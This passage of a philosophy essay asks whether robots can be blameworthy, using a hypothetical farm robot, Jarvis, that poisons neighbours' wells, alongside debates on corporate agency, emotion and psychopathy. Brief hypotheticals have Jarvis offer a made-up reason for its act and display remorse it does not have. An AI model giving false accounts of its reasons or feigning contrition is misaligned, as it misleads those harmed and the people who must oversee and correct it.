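Blame doesn't always need words. Fricker's examples include pointedly falling silent and leaving the room, and a wrongdoer can look ashamed without speaking. But language lets the neighbour say whether she objects to the fertilizer itself or to Jarvis's failure to warn her, and it lets Jarvis dispute the charge. An agent that can't reply has no way to correct a mistaken accusation. In another of Fricker's examples, someone accused of disloyalty answers that he is entitled to voice his own opinions, and Fricker notes that such a reply may persuade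 the accuser that she was making too much of it.

Suppose Jarvis replies that it expected heavy rain to dilute the fertilizer, but its records show that it never consulted a forecast. The reply is fluent and relevant, but it doesn't answer the neighbour's question. Answerability, in Shoemaker's sense, concerns the judgement behind an act, and an expectation of rain played no part in Jarvis's judgement.

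Gogoshin (2021) points out in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that people also tend to make up reasons for their behaviour after the event, so what they say about their motives is unreliable. If only accurate explanations counted, many human explanations would not count.

A made-up reason can still commit the speaker to something. Someone who says she broke a promise because her child was ill implies that a football match would not have been a good enough reason, and her friends can hold her to that. Similarly, if Jarvis now treats the weather as relevant, it will leave the fertilizer in the shed during a drought. The made-up reason can't excuse the poisoning, but asking for it had some point if Jarvis acts on it from now on, and none if Jarvis spreads the fertilizer in the drought and offers a new story.

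Investigators need more than the agent's own account to find out which reasons produced an act. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List describes Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", which would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states, much as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. Investigators could then check Jarvis's account against the record of what it had computed.

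### Companies answer for what they do

Companies already give reasons, apologise and pay compensation, although no company has a single mind. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, participants blamed a company about as much as a human. List, following Philip Pettit, gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy at every level, but no individual bore as much legal responsibility as the disaster seemed to call for. Holding the company itself responsible might have closed that gap.

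A company can decide something that every member opposes, so its decisions are not always just those of its members. Suppose Shill & Co.'s rules allow a fertilizer only if the crop needs it, the law permits it and the risk to the wells is acceptable. Three directors vote on each condition.

| | Crop needs it | Law permits it | Risk is acceptable | Use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
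| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes |

The company uses the fertilizer although every director thinks it shouldn't. If the board had also voted on the last column, it would have accepted all three conditions and rejected what follows from them. List and Pettit have proved more general results of this kind, which show that a group may be able to keep its views consistent only if some of them differ from what its members think on the same issue. The company can also give the neighbours the reasons that produced its decision, even though no director accepts all three.

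In their book *Group Agency*, which Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes, List and Pettit set three conditions for an agent to be "fit to be held responsible":

- **Normative significance:** the agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- **Judgmental capacity:** it has the understanding, and access to the evidence, that it needs to judge the options morally.
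- **Relevant control:** it has the control it needs to choose between them.

A well-run company can arguably meet all three conditions, since it can have staff who collect evidence, an ethics committee that judges the options and managers who carry out the decision. None of the conditions includes remorse or any other feeling. But the second may require some of the concepts from the previous section. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, suggests that an agent with this capacity may have concepts of harm, desert and fair distribution. She would credit an artificial agent with grasping these concepts if it behaved as though it did.

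List adds that a responsible company is "conversable", Pettit's word for an agent that we can challenge with moral reasons and that can justify itself in reply. But a company may be conversable only because its employees are. When the neighbours write to Shill & Co., a person reads the letter and understands why they are angry. List answers that conversability depends on whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, and that a machine could do this by some other mechanism. He acknowledges that a machine has no human members to rely on, and in 2021 he didn't claim that any AI system was truly conversable. Companies show that an agent without a single unified mind can answer for its acts, but because they are made up of people, they don't show that an agent without any minds could.

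### Extending responsibility to AI

List thinks AI systems could meet the same conditions, which he restates as moral agency, knowledge and control, and that being made of electronics is no barrier in principle. He doesn't conclude that machines must be responsible just because otherwise nobody would be. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which no human is to blame, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible.

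He also denies that designers and owners must bear all responsibility for what an AI system does. Parents shape their children, but we don't normally hold them responsible for what their children do as adults. Designers, owners and operators are responsible for their own part, but that may still leave a responsibility gap. List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Under this rule, Shill & Co. could not have put the simple Jarvis in charge of the fields unless somebody had agreed to answer for it.

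Dai accepts that AI systems may be able to represent complex moral judgements but doubts that they have the control needed for responsibility. An agent that judges one action better than another must also be able to take the one it judges better. Jarvis would fail this condition if it concluded that the fertilizer was too dangerous but its software followed the spraying schedule anyway. The objection works only against robots whose conclusions don't determine what they do.

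### Does it matter who built the agent?

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, deny that companies are responsible in their own right. A company acts only through the intentional actions of its members, who also choose its purpose and how it makes decisions. Hakli and Mäkelä would say that even a decision that every director opposes results from a voting procedure that the members designed. They conclude that responsibility ultimately lies with the members.

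This argument doesn't carry over to robots, which can act without continuous human control, so Hakli and Mäkelä offer another. They suppose that engineers have given a robot everything that moral agency seems to require, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its own values. They argue that the robot still might not be responsible, because of how it acquired these capacities.

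The main example comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works twelve hours a day on philosophy and loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and prefers a broader one. Their dean has Beth brainwashed without her knowledge, giving her Ann's hierarchy of values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully endorses her new life on reflection. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although they are now alike in all relevant respects. On his account, a value is not authentically the agent's own if the agent can't get rid of it and didn't arrange to be in that position.

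Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in Beth's position. Without a built-in goal, such as a reward to maximise, a robot would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. It can't get rid of this goal, which also shapes whatever it learns. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they make the same argument and also consider whether a human and a robot could together form a responsible agent.

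The standard reply is that genes and upbringing program people too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a tyrannical soldier who raises his son to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary, grows uncomfortable with killing and ends up as a peace activist. He was able to give up the values he was raised with, and Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could do the same.

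But the son presumably kept some basic drives that he never chose, and his discomfort with killing may have come from one of them. Hakli and Mäkelä also say that the compulsion need not come from an agent, so they can't exempt human drives just because nobody designed them. If having one goal it can't give up is enough to keep an agent from being responsible, humans may not be responsible either. The argument would be more plausible if it were about degree, since a Jarvis that can only ever care about potato yields has much less room to change its mind than a robot with many goals it can weigh against one another.

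### Responsibility without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set lower requirements in a 2004 paper defending what they called a "mindless morality". They define an agent as anything that interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside prompt and can adapt the rules by which it does so. They consider it a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. On their view, Jarvis could be "accountable" for the poisoning without being responsible for it, and people could respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. This kind of accountability is much weaker than Watson's, which involves resentment and a demand for an apology. According to Gogoshin, a growing trend of separating moral agency from moral responsibility began with their paper.

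According to Gogoshin's summary, Daniel Tigard thinks machines can be responsible in some senses but not others. He uses Shoemaker's distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability, the last of which requires regard for others. A social Jarvis that weighs the neighbours' health against the harvest might be answerable for its decision even if it has no regard for them. The neighbours could then reasonably ask it to explain the decision, though they shouldn't expect remorse from it.

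Gogoshin argues that ordinary blame requires much less than philosophers suppose. Her example is a man who promised to help a friend move but stayed at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts him, so he keeps his promises in future. He may do this out of respect for promises or only to avoid being resented again, and his friend can't tell which. Gogoshin concludes that blame mostly trains people to follow moral rules, and that being able to follow them reliably is enough to be morally responsible. A robot that could do so would therefore also be morally responsible and belong to the moral community.

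However, people seem to care about more than behaviour, since participants in *Guilty Artificial Minds* blamed the robot in the story far more if it knew about the pollution. Gogoshin could reply that outside stories we have to infer knowledge from behaviour. That is true, but we can use behaviour as evidence of knowledge and still care about the knowledge itself.

Her view also has trouble with persistent offenders. She holds that adults who consistently break moral rules lack the capacity that makes people responsible, even though others treat them as responsible. On this view, a robot that poisoned wells every year would be less responsible than one that did it once. Watson's view has a similar problem with people who have rejected morality, although it requires far more of an agent than hers does.

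### Blame or regulation?

Critics often reply that these less demanding views replace blame with something else. Disconnecting Jarvis or retraining it may prevent another poisoning, but people also retrain dogs and repair brakes without blaming them. Strawson similarly complained that philosophers who justified blame only by its good effects left out what people express when they resent someone, including the belief that he deserves it. An unrepentant man on his deathbed can deserve blame even though blaming him will never change what he does.

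Gogoshin concedes that a robot can't feel guilt or be forgiven, so blaming it could create a "blame vacuum" and turn it into a scapegoat. She answers that an agent can be responsible even if it is never appropriate to actively blame it. She also proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that would give victims some of what they would otherwise seek from the wrongdoer. These would help the neighbours, but most of the help would come from people other than Jarvis.

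The contrast between blame and regulation may be too sharp. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson himself as a consequentialist, someone who justifies practices by their results. Stafford (2015) reports that the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe describe blame both as social regulation and as "a deeply communicative act". On a view like theirs, people use blame to regulate behaviour by telling others what they did wrong.

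A robot could respond to blame in this sense without feeling remorse. Suppose engineers give Jarvis a penalty signal after the poisoning and it learns to avoid that fertilizer. It has adjusted to the penalty without understanding anyone's complaint. If instead it listens to the neighbour and works out that her objection also applies to a new pesticide and to a village downstream, it is responding to what she said. This requires language and theory of mind, and it would be much of what Watson and McKenna expect of a wrongdoer. A defender of Strawson could still object that Jarvis is only using the complaint as information about which acts to avoid, and does not care about the people who made it.

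## The argument from emotion and feeling

Critics of the idea of responsible machines often say that a robot can't care about the people it harms because it feels nothing. Feeling could matter for blame in several ways. An agent might need feeling to understand that an act is wrong, to be moved to avoid the act, to govern itself and respond to reasons, or to suffer punishment. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and each would require something different of Jarvis. For example, guilt involves thinking about oneself and what one has done, while even a mouse can probably feel pain.

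### Understanding that an act is wrong

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno thinks that an agent without emotions can't properly grasp the concept WRONG. He takes a neo-sentimentalist approach, explaining moral concepts through the emotions that fit an act. On such a view, to judge that Jarvis was wrong to use the fertilizer is roughly to judge that it would be fitting for Jarvis to feel guilt and for the neighbours to feel anger.

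As Semler explains in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), Rodogno compares the concept WRONG with the concept RED. He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw, but she can't grasp why some colours calm people and others tire them, because these effects depend on how the colours look. Similarly, an agent without moral emotions would miss part of the meaning of WRONG.

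The weakest premise is that missing some of these connections means lacking the concept. The blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and she might work out for herself that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. Semler also cites Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees something red, but they assume she already had the concept RED.

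A person can also know when an emotion fits without having felt it. Someone who has never been jealous can still learn when jealousy is reasonable. Rodogno further argues that people need emotions to acquire the concept WRONG as they grow up. Semler replies that a machine might acquire it from examples or definitions instead. Even if Rodogno is right on every point, Jarvis could still be reckless in the legal sense, which requires only concepts of harm.

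### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) applies the idea to ethics. Its moral zombie gives to charity and betrays its friends much as people do, but never feels empathy or remorse. Véliz argues that neither moral zombies nor algorithms can be moral agents, because both lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

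Part of Véliz's argument is that feelings motivate us to act morally. When you think of doing something that would injure somebody, you may remember what pain is like and flinch, which helps to stop you. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without passions. For a machine that feels nothing, she says, values could only be items on a list, perhaps ranked by a number. Jarvis's software could give the neighbours' health a weight of 0.8 without Jarvis caring about them.

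But Hume's principle doesn't show that the motivation has to be felt. Hume himself recognised calm passions, which we notice more through their effects than through any feeling. Many of his modern followers define a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. On that definition, the weight of 0.8 could be a desire, provided it reliably steers what Jarvis does. Véliz needs a separate reason for thinking that only felt desires can be moral motives.

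The other part of Véliz's argument is about autonomy. She considers eight meanings of the word that Nomy Arpaly has distinguished and finds that only governing oneself by one's own values and responding to reasons matter for moral agency. If a robot offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, Véliz thinks the stranger's struggle is an instruction for the robot and not a reason, partly because the robot doesn't know what aching arms feel like. Algorithms that advertise expensive, nearly worthless college courses to poor people can't ask whether this is right, or leave for more ethical work.

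The college example shows less about feeling than it seems to. The software can't quit because its designers fixed its goal, and being able to feel pain wouldn't change that. A critic might say that it lacks general intelligence. Véliz answers that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have a goal that disregards everyone's welfare. This shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral concern, but it doesn't show that moral concern requires feeling. She also cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent. But they can also feel pain, and she accepts that sentience isn't sufficient for moral agency.

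A moral zombie behaves exactly like a person, so it would leave the college job whenever a person would. To exclude it, Véliz argues that its goals aren't its own, since it can't feel that it approves of them. She describes a woman who asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie stops, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain. She assumes that endorsing a goal or grasping such a reason is partly a matter of feeling. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, reject that assumption, and most of the dispute depends on it.

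### Punishing a machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He rules out the weapon itself, for roughly the following reasons:

1. To hold an agent responsible is to treat it as a proper target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward.
2. An agent can be a proper target of punishment only if we can imagine punishing it.
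3. To punish an agent is to make it suffer, in a way that we find morally compelling.
4. No machine in existence or on the drawing board can suffer like that.
5. So no such machine can be responsible.

Sparrow argues that docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered. A grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that the robot was "suffering" because its gears needed oil or because it couldn't play chess online. For the treatment to count as punishment, we would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that met these conditions would be a person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would defeat the purpose.

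Sparrow openly assumes the third premise. Courts fine companies, which have no feelings of their own, so perhaps punishment requires only that the offender lose something as a mark of condemnation. The first premise is weaker still, because it ties blame to punishment without explanation. Suppose a farmer poisons the wells and then takes a drug that leaves him permanently unable to suffer. Nobody can now punish him in Sparrow's sense, but he is as much to blame as before. Sparrow could reply that the farmer, unlike Jarvis, was able to suffer when he acted. He would then have to explain why blame requires that ability at the time of the act if it doesn't require that the offender can be punished afterwards.

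Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, holds that a machine could be responsible whether or not anyone could punish it. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023) instead argues that engineers should want military robots to respond to moral considerations and to blame, and will one day be able to build such robots. These robots would be blameworthy, and the good effects of punishing them would be one reason to do it. Sparrow could object that a treatment which improves a robot's behaviour without hurting it is a repair rather than a punishment.

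Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, makes a broader claim, covering blame as well as punishment. He thinks the usual conditions for moral agency, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, both presuppose consciousness, although it is not an explicit part of either. He adds that it is rational to praise or censure only beings that can feel states like pride and shame.

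This last claim relies heavily on how odd it seems to scold an unconscious machine. But it may seem odd only because scolding would achieve nothing, and an agent can deserve blame even when blaming it is pointless. Himma needs to show that an agent incapable of shame does not deserve blame.

Tollon objects to any such requirement because we can't observe anyone else's inner states, even those of other humans. But jurors can't observe a defendant's intentions either, and the law still requires them to decide what those intentions were.

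### Building a moral agent that feels nothing

Semler gives the most detailed reply to these arguments. She wrote her doctoral thesis under Véliz's supervision and came to the opposite conclusion. She imagines philosophers helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent but has no phenomenal consciousness. She grants that the robot needs access consciousness, so that information is available for its reasoning and memory. She then asks whether the robot could have each of four capacities that moral agency seems to require.

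The robot must first be able to act intentionally, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions on the standard theory. Semler argues that none of these has to be felt. Her friend Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and this belief helps explain why she takes her passport to Zurich, but having it doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the desire.

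The robot also needs moral concepts, which toddlers lack even though they can act. Some of these concepts, such as EQUALITY, have no obvious connection with experience. Others are connected with experience but don't require it, just as a person can have the concept SANDPAPER without ever having touched sandpaper. For example, a promise may come with a feeling of being committed, but a person can know what promises are without that feeling.

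Responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a short path home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would not. He must recognize that the short path would injure someone, count that as a reason against taking it, and be able to choose his route accordingly. A robot could learn from a person's words or brain activity that the person was in pain, and could then give that fact weight in deciding what to do. Véliz thinks an agent must also feel moved by the reason. Semler replies that this confuses how humans usually respond to reasons with how any agent must. Feelings can also lead people to act wrongly. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has claimed that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they don't get frightened or frustrated.

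An agent might follow a moral rulebook without understanding it, so Semler adds moral understanding as a fourth capacity. She adopts a test from the philosopher Alison Hills, her other supervisor. To pass it, Jarvis would have to follow the neighbours' explanation of why the poisoning was wrong and restate it in its own words. It would also have to draw the right conclusion from the reasons, supply the reasons when given the conclusion, and do both in a similar case, such as a farmer emptying sheep dip into a stream. These are all reasoning abilities, and none obviously requires feeling.

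Some philosophers think that understanding also requires affective empathy, which means sharing what another person feels. Semler thinks that cognitive empathy, the ability to represent and reason about those feelings, can supply all the morally relevant information. She also thinks that motivation doesn't require feeling, since a robot with desires could want other people to be well off even though helping them would bring it no pleasure.

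### Can an agent grasp PAIN without feeling it?

PAIN is the hardest concept for Semler's argument because what matters about pain seems to be how it feels. She distinguishes a first-personal concept of pain, which depends on having felt it, from a third-personal one, which people use when they think about someone else's pain. A robot without consciousness could have only the second. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

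It also seems to be enough for recklessness. To decide whether the farmhand knew that the water could cause stomach cramps, a jury wouldn't ask whether he had ever had them. Jarvis would have to learn how bad cramps are from what sufferers say and do, for instance how much they would pay for relief. People rely on the same evidence when they judge pains they have never had.

Véliz agrees that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, but she thinks this is possible only because we know what some pains and pleasures are like. Semler doubts that so little experience can make such empathy possible. If Mel has been sad, it doesn't follow that she understands depression, and a depressed person might reasonably object if she claimed to. Nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, yet people can understand why it would be wrong to make one suffer.

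These examples are effective against the idea that we understand other people's pain by scaling up our own, but less so against a more modest view. Someone who has burnt a finger knows at first hand why a creature would want pain to stop, and can suppose that the octopus's state is bad in the same general way. A robot would know that pain is bad only from what others report, like a deaf critic who knows from reviews that a singer was flat. Semler admits that she can't point to any agent that understands morality without any experience at all, but she argues that her opponents must explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt some pain would help an agent to understand the rest of morality.

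### Where the reply depends on functionalism

Semler's reply is strongest against opponents who mistake a limitation of present software for a result of having no feelings. Véliz describes a program that tries to avoid causing suffering by never making people cry, which would stop it from vaccinating children. The program's rule is too crude, and a robot that could deliberate about exceptions might avoid this mistake without feeling anything. The reply is also strong on motivation, since most philosophers accept that people sometimes do the right thing without expecting to feel better for it.

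Semler's argument is weaker on beliefs and desires. Kaitlyn's belief about Switzerland shows that a particular belief needn't be conscious, but Kaitlyn herself is conscious. Unfelt states might count as beliefs only in a creature that has some felt ones, just as the banknotes sitting in wallets and tills wouldn't be money if nobody ever spent any. Semler discusses a similar objection about moral understanding, but it applies just as well to the beliefs and desires that her robot needs to act at all.

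Semler also appeals to zombies in her reply to Rodogno. She says that a zombie will use concepts in the same ways as a human because it functions exactly as a human does. Rodogno could accept this and still deny that the zombie fully grasps WRONG, because on his view grasping the concept takes more than using it as others do. Similarly, Véliz can accept that a zombie steps off the woman's foot at the right moment and deny that it understands why it should. The example persuades only people who already think that the right functions are enough.

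Semler acknowledges that her argument won't persuade people who, like Strawson, consider emotions central to responsibility. In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that existing AI systems don't meet her conditions, and that a lack of consciousness would keep even a genuine artificial moral agent out of some roles in the moral community. A robot that understood what it had done to the neighbours could explain itself and offer compensation, but without consciousness it couldn't feel the remorse that, according to Fricker, blame is meant to produce. Whether that makes it less blameworthy or only a less satisfying target of blame depends on which account of blame is right.

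### A robot that learns distress

The emotional Jarvis closely resembles robots the engineers Angelica Lim and Hiroshi Okuno built. Their field, developmental robotics, tries to make robots learn as children do. Lim describes the approach in *Robots grow up* (Robohub, 2016). In these robots, as in Jarvis, distress means something is wrong, such as a low battery, and flourishing means everything is working normally. A very loud noise can also cause distress by overwhelming the microphones.

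A human caregiver treats the robot much as parents treat a baby, playing with it happily when it is flourishing and comforting it in a slow, sorrowful voice when it is in distress. The robot learns which kinds of voice and movement go with which internal state. Lim and Okuno trained a robot called MEI on the comforting and approving tones that people use with infants. Afterwards, it associated new happy voices with flourishing 90% of the time and new sad voices with distress 84%.

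The robot also learns how to express its states. If its caregiver comforts it, the robot later shows distress through slow speech and movements, which people recognise as sadness. If its caregiver scolds it, the same distress looks like anger. Lim notes that many researchers define emotion as a reaction with five components, and illustrates them with the example of a person who has injured herself.

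| Component | The injured person | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily change | Her heart pounds | Yes, a counterpart: a hot motor or a low battery |
| Expression | She yelps | Yes, learned from the caregiver |
| Cognitive processing, including appraisal of what the event means for her | She tells herself not to panic | Very little: the robot registers that something is wrong |
| Action | She phones for help | None in Lim's account, apart from the expression |
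| Feeling | She is afraid | No evidence of any |

Whether the robot has an emotion therefore depends on how many components an emotion needs and whether feeling is one of them. But even if Jarvis counts as having emotions, that would do little to make it blameworthy. Sparrow gives friction in a robot's gears as an example of "suffering" that wouldn't satisfy a grieving relative, and Jarvis's distress over an overheating motor is very similar. Rodogno requires moral emotions, and distress over a low battery isn't one because nobody is at fault. Semler thinks the robot could be a moral agent without emotion or feeling.

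The most promising part is the link between other people's voices and the robot's own state. If a neighbour's cry distressed Jarvis, and the distress made it change what it was doing, it would have a crude counterpart of affective empathy. However, a robot built only to end its own distress could do so by switching off its microphones. A state closer to guilt would need to be about the harm itself. It would arise when Jarvis learned that it had made people ill, prompt it to help them, and make it less willing to take such a risk again. A functionalist could take that state seriously as a moral emotion, but Véliz would still ask whether Jarvis felt anything.

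### Is the appearance of emotion enough?

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has suggested that robots may not need real emotions to take part in moral life. He accepts that current robots have no feelings, and thinks robots that only followed rules would be dangerous, rather like psychopaths. But engineers might one day build "quasi-moral" robots that learn to appear to have emotions and be fully moral. He finds this less troubling than it may sound, because human morality relies on appearances too. We can't directly check whether other people are sorry, so we go by how they look and what they say and do.

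The appearance of emotion may be enough for many social purposes. Lim's aim is partly practical, since a robot that walks sluggishly when its battery is low is easier to understand than one with a panel of lights and beeps. For blame, it also matters whether the appearance is accurate. A remorseful face is useful evidence about a person because remorse often causes it, even though people can fake it, but designers can give a robot the same face whatever is going on inside it. The problem is worse with Lim's robots, because whether their distress looks like sorrow or anger depends on how somebody treated them during training.

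Véliz shares Kneer and Stuart's worry that blaming machines lets the people behind them off lightly, and thinks it would make those people more reckless. They would be more likely to get off lightly if the robot looked suitably ashamed. Shill & Co. could send Jarvis to apologise to the neighbours, and some of them might be angry with the robot when they should be angry with the company.

Banning emotional expression in robots would be an overreaction, because an expression can be accurate even if nothing is felt. People who see the sluggish walk can correctly infer that the battery is low. If Jarvis hung its head beside the poisoned wells, it would mislead the neighbours about its feelings, and also about its future behaviour unless it had changed so that it wouldn't take the same risk again.

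## People in whom these capacities come apart

Most adults can understand harm, work out what others are thinking, answer a complaint and feel sorry, so their cases can't show which of these capacities blame requires. Psychopathy, autism and early childhood are more useful because some of the capacities are weak while others are strong. If someone who lacks one of the capacities still deserves blame, then blame doesn't require that capacity.

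The table compares these cases with the social Jarvis. The entries for people are generalisations with many exceptions.

| | Concepts of harm | Theory of mind | Conversation | Feeling for others | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with psychopathy | Yes | Good | Good | Weak | Responsible in law; philosophers disagree |
| Autistic adult | Yes | Varies widely | Varies widely | Usually present | Responsible, occasionally with an excuse |
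| Three-year-old | Simple ones | Limited | Simple | Present | Scolded, but not responsible in law |
| Social Jarvis | Yes | Yes | Yes | None described | Blamed by readers of the story |

### Moral rules and classroom rules

Researchers usually diagnose psychopathy with Robert Hare's checklist of twenty traits, which include superficial charm, lying, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. The usual threshold is a score of 30 out of 40. According to the review *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, people with psychopathy do as well as others on tests of theory of mind, unless the tests involve emotions. They are worse than others at recognising sad and frightened faces.

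The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compared psychopaths to colour-blind people who call grass green because everyone else does. He thought psychopaths repeated moral words without understanding them. If he was right, they may have an excuse for the wrong they do.

Psychologists have tested for this blindness by asking people about two kinds of wrong. Talking in class is a conventional wrong, and most people agree it would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Hitting another child is a moral wrong, and it would still be unacceptable with the teacher's permission. Children can make this distinction from about age three.

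In 1995 the psychologist R. J. R. Blair gave a test of this kind to ten psychopathic men in a treatment facility. He expected them to treat moral rules like classroom rules. Instead, they tended to treat classroom rules like moral ones, saying that breaking them would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed it. Blair suggested that the men hoped for early release and wanted to look reformed. Other writers have replied that the men may have regarded all rules as moral.

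Sackris notes in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that only six of the ten men failed to make the distinction as other people do, so an influential claim about psychopaths rests on six people. With a sample this small, the true rate of failure could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A later study by Blair and colleagues supports a narrower claim. In it, eighteen psychopathic men in prison for murder or manslaughter sweated less than other men when shown pictures of crying faces, but reacted normally to pictures of a coiled snake or a shark's mouth.

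In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove prisoners' incentive to look virtuous. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them that exactly half would be wrong even without a rule against them. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the list. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

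Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, thinks this conclusion was premature. By his account, the new test asked the prisoners what ordinary people would consider wrong, not what they themselves considered wrong. An anthropologist could pass such a test about a community whose morality she rejects. The prisoners also knew that exactly half the items were moral, so one who felt sure about most of them could work out the rest. Total psychopathy scores did not predict performance on the test, but prisoners who scored higher on the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse.

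Some later studies suggest that people can know what is right without caring about it. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues gave 102 students dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person for the greater good. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The participants were students, not diagnosed psychopaths. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* suggests that standard dilemmas may miss a real deficit because they test abstract principles rather than judgements about causing distress.

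Sackris says that every attempt to repeat Blair's 1995 result has failed. This is a slight overstatement, since one of the studies he cites found a partial deficit. According to Levy, the young participants in that study could tell moral wrongs from conventional ones but could not reliably use an authority's permission to tell them apart. Still, a 2020 review of 25 years of research found that psychopaths were as capable of moral judgement as other people. The evidence suggests that psychopathic offenders generally know what others consider wrong, but it is much less clear whether they see another person's suffering as a reason to stop.

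Sackris also argues that a purely moral blindness is implausible. The brain seems to have no separate faculty for moral judgement, so he doubts that anyone could lose moral judgement and keep the rest of their judgement. But a red-green colour-blind driver has trouble with traffic lights even though the brain has no separate faculty for reading them. Similarly, a psychopath could have good general judgement but get too little information from other people's distress.

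### Should we excuse psychopaths?

Levy would excuse many psychopaths from most of the blame, even if they know the moral rules. He thinks blame should depend on what an act expresses, and that a psychopath's act expresses less than the same act by someone else. Suppose a psychopath in a slave-owning society breaks the local rules by refusing to help hunt down an escaped slave. He isn't defying morality, because the rule he breaks isn't a genuine moral rule. Robbing a pensioner does break a genuine moral rule, but the two acts look the same to him, since each only breaks a rule that other people care about. Levy concludes that his ignorance of the difference seems to excuse him.

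But the psychopath can see that the pensioner is suffering because of him, which makes the two cases different. T. M. Scanlon holds that a person who sees no reason to avoid injuring me has still taken a position on whether my injury matters. On this view, as on Talbert's view of the slaveholder, the psychopath deserves blame for the contempt in his act. Levy replies that the psychopath can't ignore a moral reason he has never recognised as one.

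Levy's other argument is about the concept PERSON. Persons have plans that stretch over years, and killing them is especially bad partly because it cuts those plans short. Levy argues that some psychopaths don't understand this because they can barely imagine their own futures. One prisoner said he meant to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he wasn't qualified to be any of them. Another said he felt no worse about the people he had hurt than about squashing a bug. Levy thinks such people can intend to cause pain but can't intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer.

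However, a poor sense of one's own future may not prevent someone from understanding other people. In 2007 Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues tested two people whose brain injuries had left them unable to recall events from their own lives. Both did as well as others on tests of theory of mind. Understanding that a stranger has a life's work probably takes more than those tests measure, so Levy could still be right. He acknowledges that his argument doesn't cover psychopaths who plan well, including those who succeed in business.

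Criminal law generally doesn't treat psychopathy as an excuse. Insanity defences are mainly for people who don't know what they are doing or that it is wrong, such as someone with severe delusions. Psychopaths know what they are doing and that it is against the law. Defence lawyers can still use the diagnosis to argue for a lighter sentence. At the 2009 sentencing of Brian Dugan, a diagnosed psychopath, the neuroscientist Kent Kiehl told an Illinois jury that emotion probably didn't inform Dugan's choices in the ordinary way. The jury sentenced Dugan to death.

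### Autism as the reverse case

Philosophers have often treated autism as the opposite of psychopathy. On the traditional view, autistic people find it hard to tell what others think and feel, but few of them are callous. Jeanette Kennett used this contrast in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002). If empathy made people moral agents, autistic people should be as amoral as psychopaths, because in her view they lack it even more conspicuously. Yet many are conscientious, if sometimes clumsy. Kennett took this to favour Immanuel Kant, who based morality on reason rather than feeling, over Hume.

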